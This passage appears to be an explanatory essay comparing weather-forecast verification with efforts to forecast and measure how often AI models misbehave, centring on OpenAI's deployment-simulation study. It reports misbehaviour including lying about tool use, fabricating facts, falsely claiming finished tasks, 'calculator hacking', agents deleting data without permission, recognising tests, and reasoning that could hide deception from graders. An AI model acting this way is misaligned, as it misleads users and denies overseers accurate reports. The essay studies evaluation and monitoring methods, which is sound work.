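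Wilson describes another check, which ranks the observed value among the members' values. With 50 members, the observed value can fall in 51 places, including one below all the members and one above them. If every place is equally likely, it should fall outside the members' range 2/51 of the time, or about 4%. If it falls outside 20% of the time, the ensemble is too narrow.

An ensemble can pass this test without being useful. If its members were the weather on the same date in 50 past years, the real value would usually fall in each position among the ranked members about equally often. This ensemble would be no better than climatology, so forecasters also need a measure of skill.

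Palmer reports that the spread of ECMWF's early ensembles was somewhat too small outside the tropics after a week, and much too small in the tropics after only three days. Larger changes to the starting state could have corrected the spread at one week, but would have made it too large in the first few days.

The ensembles did not account for errors in the model itself. Every member used the same approximate formulas for clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the model's grid, so an error in one formula affected them all. Palmer and a colleague, Martin Miller, added random variations to the combined effect of these processes, in proportion to the size of that effect. A later version of this scheme improved probability forecasts in the tropics by the equivalent of about four days.

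They decided against the simpler method of varying the constants within each formula. Palmer argued that this would underestimate the uncertainty, because the formulas themselves might have the wrong form.

By 2016, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble closely matched its forecast error for the 500 hPa pressure pattern north of the tropics, while the American and British ensembles still had too little spread. Palmer thinks the way ECMWF altered its starting conditions helped, although the three systems also differed in other ways. In a separate test that supports his view, ECMWF's ensemble had much too little spread without these alterations.

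### What an ensemble would be for an AI system

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often the model misbehaves. The researcher can also reword the question, which is closer to what forecasters do when they alter the starting state. A third option is to retrain the model with a different random seed, which changes random choices such as the order of the training examples. This resembles varying the weather model itself.

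Repeated sampling has an advantage over a weather ensemble because each sampled answer is something the AI system did, while each ensemble member is only a simulation of the atmosphere. If 30 of 1,000 answers to a question are deceptive, the researcher has measured the rate of deception for that question directly, without needing a theory of how the model works. The researcher still does not know whether users will ask similar questions.

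Retraining is much more expensive. A developer might repeat a small fine-tuning run 50 times, but could hardly afford to repeat the full training of its largest model that often. Researchers usually have only one member of that ensemble, so they cannot tell whether the model's behaviour was typical of the training method or partly luck.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that test results vary considerably, including one by Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) on how random seeds affect fine-tuning and *Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues, 2026) on sensitivity to the wording of prompts. In their own tests, Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and took at least 30 samples per question. In some tests, they also changed the worked examples before the question.

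### Consistent and varying errors

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the model's error, or how far its average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

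For one of their tasks, they had models repair software and counted 1 for each automatic check that the new code passed and 0 for each that it failed. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the time on 100 checks:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A always fails the same 10 checks | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Model B fails every check 10% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

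A forecaster who knows which checks model A fails can predict its results perfectly. For model B, the best forecast is a 10% chance of failure on each attempt. Running each check three times and taking the majority result lowers model B's failure rate to 2.8% but leaves model A's at 10%.

Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged the answers of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to difficult science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, but the bias did not change.

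They also tested three other models or families of models from 2025, which newer systems have since overtaken. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variation made up a larger share of their errors. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But even among answers to the same question, errors varied more when a model reasoned for longer than usual, though accuracy was about the same. On easy questions, larger models made errors that were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to vary more, but this trend was noisy.

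An AI system's reasoning resembles Lorenz's artificial weather in that each step starts from the result of the previous one, so errors can accumulate. But a model can sometimes correct an earlier mistake. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate what caused the variation.

Some of the questions concerned safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. A researcher who asked only once would have learned little about its other answers. These questions test a model's descriptions of itself, which may not match its behavior.

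Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their measurements give only limited support for this, because most of the tasks had a known right answer and the researchers did not think the models had been trained towards a seriously wrong goal on them. They worry that if developers do train a model towards the wrong goal, the consistent part of its error would become the larger part as the model improves.

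Variance can also conceal a consistent habit. Suppose a model deceives users only when they seem unlikely to check its work, and one in ten versions of a prompt gives this impression. A researcher who treated all the versions as repetitions of one prompt would count the deception as mostly variance. Sorting the answers by version would reveal the pattern, so researchers should record which version produced each answer and not just the overall rate.

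### When all the runs are wrong together

If 1,000 samples from a model all behave well, they may do so for the same reason, such as the model having recognised the test. More samples would then make the estimate more precise but no better at predicting behaviour in deployment. Retraining with new seeds would not help if every version learned from the training data to recognise the test.

A formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit of an ensemble. If n forecasts have equally large errors and the correlation between any two of them is ρ (rho), then

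mean squared error of the average = mean squared error of one forecast × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 50 forecasts and a correlation of 0, the error falls to 2% of its original size. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 51%, so the 50 forecasts are worth about as much as two independent ones. Adding more forecasts could not reduce the error below 50%.

Using different models helps only if their errors differ. Palmer describes an American ensemble of 20 short-range forecasts from several weather models. The forecasts still varied much too little when predicting radar signals of heavy rain. AI models may have the same problem, since Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that more capable models make more similar errors.

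Weather forecasters learned that their ensembles were too narrow when real errors kept exceeding the spread. Alignment researchers could run the same check. Before a release, they could write ten sets of prompts, each meant to imitate ordinary use, and measure how often the model misbehaves on each set. They could later compare these rates with the rate in deployment. If deployment were like an eleventh set, its rate would fall outside the range of the other ten about 18% of the time. If it fell outside on most releases, the sets would be too similar or would share a fault.

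## Machine-learned weather models

### Patterns, physics and patterns again

Since about 2022, some of the most accurate weather forecasts have come from programs that learn from past weather and contain no equations of motion. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (Balaji, 2020) describes a long contest between physics and pattern recognition in forecasting. Vilhelm Bjerknes planned to compute the weather from physical laws, but he eventually gave up, partly because war cut off his supply of global data, and went back to mapping air masses and the boundaries between them.

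Physics became the main basis for weather forecasting after the ENIAC forecasts. Balaji thought machine learning might reverse this, partly because computer processors had stopped getting faster but could still do more arithmetic in parallel, which suits neural networks. But he warned that people can make "skilful predictions innocent of any understanding", and that a method based on past cases cannot predict anything when no past case resembles the present.

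### How a learned model makes a forecast

Pangu-Weather, one of the first successful learned models, describes the air with 69 numbers at each of about a million points around the globe. These numbers include temperature, humidity and wind at 13 heights, and a few surface measurements. A complete weather map therefore contains about 72 million numbers.

During training, the model receives a weather map from a past moment and predicts the map a few hours later. Training then adjusts the model's weights to bring the prediction closer to the actual map, usually by reducing the mean squared error. Most of these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Four maps a day from 1979 to 2017 provide about 57,000 examples.

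To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next starting map. Pangu-Weather has separate versions for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a 32-hour forecast takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps.

Richardson's colleagues also relied on old maps, but they had to find a single map that matched the current one. A neural network fits one large formula to all the maps at once, so it can calculate a forecast even when no single map is a good match. Once trained, it is also 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physical model, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

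### Matching the physical models

ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into service in February 2025. ECMWF trained it first on ERA5 and then on its own more recent weather maps. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares AIFS with physical models, other learned models and hybrids of the two. Eleven institutions contributed ten-day forecasts, starting every three days throughout 2024. The organisers chose that year because many learned models were trained on data up to 2022.

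The first results cover the temperature about 5.5 km up. ECMWF's physical model had smaller errors than the other centres' physical models. Several learned models based on GraphCast, a Google DeepMind design, did about as well, and AIFS did better. The Chinese weather service's learned model had the smallest errors after the first week, but it did so by smoothing out details it could not predict.

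Scoring forecasts by squared error favours this smoothing. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 metres per second in one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecaster who picks one town is right half the time. Otherwise the forecast is wrong in both towns and the squared errors add up to 20² + 20², or 800, so the average is 400. Another forecaster predicts a rise of 10 in both towns. That weather cannot happen, but the squared errors always add up to 10² + 10², or 200, which is half the first forecaster's average.

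Brier worried that forecasters might choose their forecasts to get a good score. Training a learned model adjusts it to do well on a score, so a good result on that score is weaker evidence of quality than the same result from a physical model. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that all the learned models they examined had too little energy in wind patterns smaller than about 2,000 km.

The hybrids use a learned model to steer the large-scale pattern of a physical model, which fills in the rest. The Canadian and British hybrids had errors close to those of ECMWF's physical model, and they kept much more of the small-scale detail. Their errors were 0.1 to 0.2°C larger than those of the learned models that guided them, probably because they predicted detail that could turn out to be wrong.

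Routine verification probably helped learned models gain acceptance so quickly. Forecasters already had agreed scores and decades of results, so developers could show that a new model's forecasts were good without first explaining how the model worked.

### Tests of the physics

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) investigated whether Pangu-Weather had learned anything like physics. They started from average weather for the season, adjusted the model so that this weather stayed constant, and then added a disturbance in one place. A disturbance takes time to spread in the real atmosphere, but they expected the model to change the weather all over the world at once, since nothing in its training prevented this.

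It did not. In all four experiments, the disturbance spread and developed roughly as theory predicts:

- Slight, steady heating over part of the tropics produced waves that travelled into both hemispheres over the following 20 days.
- A dip in the pressure pattern over the North Pacific grew into a realistic series of winter storms.
- An area of low pressure with no matching wind drew air inwards. The wind then turned because of the Earth's rotation, and after six hours it blew nearly along the lines of equal pressure. Richardson's forecast had failed because of a similar imbalance between wind and pressure.
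- A weak low over the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hPa below normal. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the moisture from the air, the storm died.

These results are hard to explain if the model only reproduces maps from its training data, because none of those maps looked like these starting conditions. But Hakim and Masanam judged the results mainly by their general pattern and did not run the same experiments on a physical model. A model could pass these tests and still get the strength of an extreme storm wrong.

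### Withheld hurricanes

Sun and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet, NVIDIA's learned weather model. They removed every map with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics from the training data. This removed a quarter of the maps, including roughly all those showing hurricanes of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they trained one version on all the maps and another after removing a quarter of the maps at random from those without strong hurricanes. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

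All three versions were about equally accurate for ordinary weather around the world. The two trained on strong hurricanes also predicted the Category 5 storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong hurricanes failed to predict the Category 5 storms. Its storms barely deepened below 980 hPa, while Category 5 storms in this archive fall below 970 hPa. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

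Each version of the model made 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023, from 51 starting states and five sets of weights, and all of them missed the storm's true strength. A forecaster who relied on agreement between ensemble members would have been confident in a wrong forecast.

Two more versions were trained without strong hurricanes from just one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They forecast storms in that ocean much better than the version trained without any strong hurricanes. The version trained without strong Pacific storms even matched the fully trained one on three of 13 Pacific storms. So the model could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another.

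The model could not do the same with winter storms from higher latitudes, although many of them had pressures just as low. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what drives the storms. Hurricanes are powered by heat from condensing moisture, and their winds strengthen steadily as the pressure falls. Winter storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, and their winds are less closely related to pressure. A meteorologist who knew this could have guessed which storms would help the model, but its average score did not indicate which ones would.

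Alignment researchers could copy this design by withholding the most serious known failures from a forecasting method, then checking whether it predicts them from milder ones.

### Record-breaking weather

The hurricane experiment covered one model and one kind of storm. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several learned models on heat, cold and wind. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places during the same weather event.

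Over the whole year, most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with conditions beyond their training data.

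But a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is seldom extreme. If tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42°C and a 90% chance of reaching only 36°C, the average is 36.6°C. If someone examines only the days that reached 42°C, this forecast looks 5.4 degrees too low, while a forecaster who says 42°C every day looks perfect. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also used measures that count false alarms. HRES still did better on those measures.

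Zhang then worked on a second study, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which scored the same forecasts for 2022 in several ways. Its miss and false-alarm rates for heat records, combined over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, work out as follows for every 100 records that occurred:

| | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
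|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (learned) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

This is Finley's problem again. HRES made 146 errors for every 100 records, while never predicting a record would have produced only 100. Aurora, a Microsoft model, made 84. But HRES does better than Aurora on Gilbert's first score, which ignores correct forecasts of "no record" (0.27 against 0.24).

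Biegert and colleagues found similar reversals with scores that also measure the size of the errors. HRES was generally best when they scored only the records that occurred. When they used a score that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, HRES was much worse than the learned models at longer ranges. They split this second score into parts, much as Murphy had split the Brier score, and found that most of the difference came from calibration, while the two kinds of forecast contained similar amounts of information about extremes.

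The physical model is therefore a better choice for someone who mainly worries about missing a heatwave and can tolerate false alarms. Learned models may still be able to predict records.

### Learned ensembles

A fairer test compares probabilistic forecasts from both kinds of model. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on land temperatures in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physical ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

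Weather services usually correct their ensembles statistically before issuing a forecast. A simple correction reduced the share of records that the physical ensemble missed to 9–16%, but it improved the ensemble's Brier score by only 14%, so the learned ensembles still scored better.

The results depended on which map of the observed weather the researchers treated as true. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for the year and ECMWF's operational maps 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned ensembles clearly won when Wessel and colleagues used the operational maps, on which these models had trained, but not always when they used ERA5. The learned ensembles also won when judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin.

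*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles and also found them ahead on record heat and cold in nearly every comparison with ERA5. Results for wind were mixed. However, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on record heat two days ahead came from giving less probability to records that never happened. That is useful, but the model was no better at predicting the records that did happen.

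These studies overturn the claim that physical models are generally better at predicting record heat. They are consistent with the hurricane experiment because they define records locally. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on global data has examples of it. Sun and colleagues removed strong hurricanes in all regions from the training data, so their model had nothing similar to learn from.

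More training examples can help models forecast hurricanes too. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from a database of past storms and has run live since June 2025. It predicts storms' strength better than specialised physical models do. This shows that learned models can forecast strong hurricanes, but not that they could forecast one stronger than any in the database.

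### Skill and physical reliability

Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, argue that a model can forecast skilfully without being physically reliable. It might predict ozone pollution well because ozone tends to rise with temperature, then fail when wildfire smoke changes that relationship. They also describe a version of Aurora that forecasts individual pollutants skilfully up to five days ahead but does not preserve the chemical relationship between ozone and nitrogen oxides.

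FourCastNet had a similar fault. In real hurricanes, the wind well above the surface nearly balances the pressure differences around the centre. Sun and colleagues found that this balance broke down within about 200 km of the centre in FourCastNet's forecasts, even in the version that was trained on strong hurricanes and predicted their strength fairly well. A physical fault therefore does not always ruin a forecast, but it gives researchers a reason to be cautious before they have seen the model fail.

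Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that learned models still largely rely on physical models for both their training data and their starting maps. In ERA5, for example, ECMWF used a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. Some newer systems learn directly from observations, but according to Kelp and colleagues they are not yet as accurate.

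Alignment researchers can also try to learn forecasts from past cases, but they have no shared archive comparable to ERA5.

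## OpenAI's forecasts of how often its models misbehave

OpenAI has a private archive of past cases in the conversations people have had with its chatbot, ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues use these conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, a method they call deployment simulation. They then count how often the model does misbehave. Few AI studies come closer to the way meteorologists verify their forecasts.

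### Five steps

When OpenAI is about to replace an old model with a new one, the method works like this:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions that another AI model, the grader, will use to recognise each fault. If the grader finds a fault in 20 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
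5. After the release, the grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

The simulation covers only one reply, although in a real conversation the new model's answers would affect what the user wrote next. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven involve content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

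The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed their forecasts and scoring rules in a public registry on 6 March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed revised forecasts. The outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March, but nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April, the day after filing the revised forecasts. Those forecasts still came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

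### Three hypotheses

The researchers registered three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than the previous-rate baseline, the forecast of no change from the last model.
- They would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's older tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

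They judged the first two with a form of the log score, averaged over the categories. If neither method were better, the difference between their scores in each category would be equally likely to favour either one. The researchers tried every way of assigning the 20 differences to one side or the other, more than a million combinations. The p-value is the share of these that favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did, so a small value is evidence for the simulation.

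| Forecasts | Categories where simulation beat the previous rate | p | Categories where simulation beat the older tests | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The corrections in the last row fixed two mistakes that the researchers found after seeing the outcomes. One was a programming error in the estimates from the older tests. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better, and the researchers reported them.

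The first hypothesis therefore failed. The second has some support, but the researchers do not count it as confirmed, because they made the corrections after they knew the results.

The older tests were also easy to beat on this measure, because they do not predict rates. To get a rate, the researchers compared each test's results for three earlier models with the rates measured after release, and fitted a line to the logarithms. Three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 passed every test for non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted only 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the measured rate was 11.4. This category and two others account for nearly all of the simulation's advantage.

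The results were consistent with the third hypothesis, since an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. A fault at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, and the researchers assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. Their evidence for this is one earlier fault they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The audit found this fault when they ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. But the fault was fairly common, and the audit could still miss a rarer or subtler one.

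### Rising or falling

A developer may care less about the exact rate of a fault than about whether it will become more common. The older tests cover nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. The measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases, while the older tests did so in seven.

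Three of the older tests' six misses were ties rather than predictions in the wrong direction. All three concerned extremist content, where no model had ever failed the test, so it could not predict a change in either direction. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts.

Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so a developer cannot rely on the forecast only in those cases. In the other 14 cases, the simulation was right eight times and the older tests nine times, about as often as guessing would be.

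The cases where the simulation predicted a large change are more useful to examine, since a developer would know these in advance. Based on the rounded rates that Williams and colleagues publish, there were 12 such cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 10. That is good evidence that a large predicted change in forbidden content deserves attention.

### The last model's rate

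The simulation did less well against the previous-rate baseline. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation's forecast | Measured rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
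| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. These two results almost cancelled out on the log score, as did the results for 17 other categories. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, which gave the baseline the better total score.

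A result that depends so heavily on one category is close to a draw. It does not show that the simulation has no skill, but concluding that the two methods are equally good would also be risky. The log score also gives more weight to common faults. The simulation lost more on fabricated facts, where its forecast was 2.5 times too low, than on calculator hacking. Someone who thinks a rare fault is much more harmful than a common one would need a score that accounts for harm.

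Some of the study's other figures are less impressive when compared with the baseline. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and measured rates. The study's correlation was 0.91 over three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the baseline, which is the previous rate. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both, and the largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the baseline.

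Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. It was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The first comparison favours the simulation because the previous rate is off by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category, and the second favours the previous rate because it is always off by less than that. Judging learned weather models only on record-breaking days causes the same kind of distortion.

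News coverage left much of this out. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, but does not mention that the simulation failed to beat the baseline of the previous rate. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), compares the simulation with that baseline only for rates that changed substantially.

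The ENIAC forecasts also had a mixed record against persistence, which had the smaller error in three of the four cases but a worse S1 score. In both studies the new method captured some real changes, but a constant error or a few large ones made its average worse. However, the S1 comparison used all four ENIAC forecasts, whereas the simulation beats the previous rate only when nearly half of the categories are left out.

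Many of GPT-5.4's rates were also close to GPT-5.2's, which made a forecast of no change hard to beat. Meteorologists call this a persistence forecast, and it also does well in settled weather but cannot predict a storm. The study has so far scored blind forecasts for only one model, so researchers will need more releases, including some where behaviour changes sharply, to find out whether the simulation gives reliable warnings.

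### Where the errors came from

The researchers were able to find out a good deal about why their forecasts failed. A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these causes, they ran the simulation again after the release, this time starting from conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. This gives a third rate for each fault, between the forecast and the measured rate:

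measured ÷ forecast = (measured ÷ third rate) × (third rate ÷ forecast)

The first factor on the right is the error from the simulated environment, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same in both rates. The second is the error from the change in conversations. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

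Lynch diagnosed Richardson's failed forecast in much the same way, then showed that the corrected method gave a sensible answer. To do the same, OpenAI would have to show that the repaired simulation gives accurate forecasts for a later model.

Developers can check the environment before a release by simulating the old model and comparing the result with its known rates. For GPT-5.2, this gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, while the measured rate was 56.0. If the simulation underestimates the new model by the same proportion, the forecast for GPT-5.4 should be

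36.5 × 56.0 ÷ 37.6 = 54.4

The measured rate was 63.4, so this correction removes most of the error. But applying it to all nine kinds of forbidden content in the comparison would have improved only four of the forecasts, because the simulation's errors varied too much.

The conversations also cause some error, because a fault's rate can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical fault's rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Some of this variation may occur because OpenAI updates the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. This might also improve the baseline, since last week's rate could be a better guide than an average over the old model's whole deployment.

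### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts in system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. The first was in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), where OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. If OpenAI measured both in the same way, this estimate was closer to the eventual 63.4 than the revised forecast of 36.5 was.

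In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the method as "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had changed the simulation so much by July that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened. The April forecast for GPT-5.5 was about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000, while the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, was 8.6. But the two models did not differ significantly in harassment in the July simulations, so most of the drop probably came from the change in measurement.

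Forecasters need both to improve their methods and to score the forecasts they have already made. OpenAI could keep a copy of each simulation and grader until it has checked the forecasts made with them, much as the American weather centre kept its old single-layer model.

The newer simulation seems more realistic. When OpenAI used it to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but the earlier simulation also made calculator hacking look rare in GPT-5.4, so the result needs checking against real conversations.

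AI agents that work on software are harder to simulate than chatbots because they read files, run programs and send requests over networks, and can take hundreds of these actions in a single task. Researchers can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it would damage them, so Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When the simulating model had no further help, a third model comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and some live services that it could read but not change.

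OpenAI uses this method to forecast how its agents will behave when its own staff use them. The simulation predicted that serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that monitoring of real internal use then showed increases of similar size. For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, in which the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but there could be other sources of error. Astra's reasoning also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

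### A test with public conversations

People outside OpenAI cannot run these simulations on its private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether they could use WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers shared these conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the rates of 19 faults in the new replies with the rates in real use.

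The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Even with errors this large, they separated common faults from rare ones, because the most common faults occur 10,000 times as often as the rarest. The method also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although it used conversations two years older than the model. In the main study's version of this test, forecasts from WildChat correctly picked which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

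The forecasts were much worse for the six faults most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme cases may have inflated this figure, since the average error for all misaligned behaviour was only a factor of 3.6. The forecasts were weak here because about two-thirds of the WildChat sample consists of conversations with at most two messages from the user, which provide little evidence of how a model behaves when it works for hours with files and programs.

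Outsiders usually can't read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, since a confident answer may give the grader no sign of the uncertainty in the hidden reasoning.

They also compared 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured models trained in a similar way to itself. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could have shared the bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

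### Who keeps the score

In the main study, OpenAI made the forecasts, chose the faults to count, supplied the conversations and built the grader. Even if everyone involved is honest, the forecasts and the results can share the same error. If 20 replies in 100,000 are deceptive both in the simulation and after the release, a grader that misses half of them will find about ten per 100,000 each time, and the forecast will look accurate. The comparison tests whether the simulation resembles real use, but it can't reveal a fault that the grader misses in both. Weather centres had a similar problem when each compared its forecasts with its own map of the observed weather.

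The grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect several kinds of deception. If later models' written reasoning no longer reveals them, the predicted and measured rates could both fall while the real rate stayed the same.

The choice of conversations also leaves gaps. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, the company's coding tool, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. There were good legal and practical reasons for these exclusions, but the measured rates apply only to the remaining conversations. A model might behave differently when working through a company's files.

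OpenAI has nevertheless given its critics more information than most developers do. Because the researchers published the forecast, the previous rate and the outcome for all 20 faults, other people can recalculate the scores, as Gilbert did with Finley's tornado forecasts. But they have no independent record of the outcomes like the one coastguards kept for FitzRoy's warnings.

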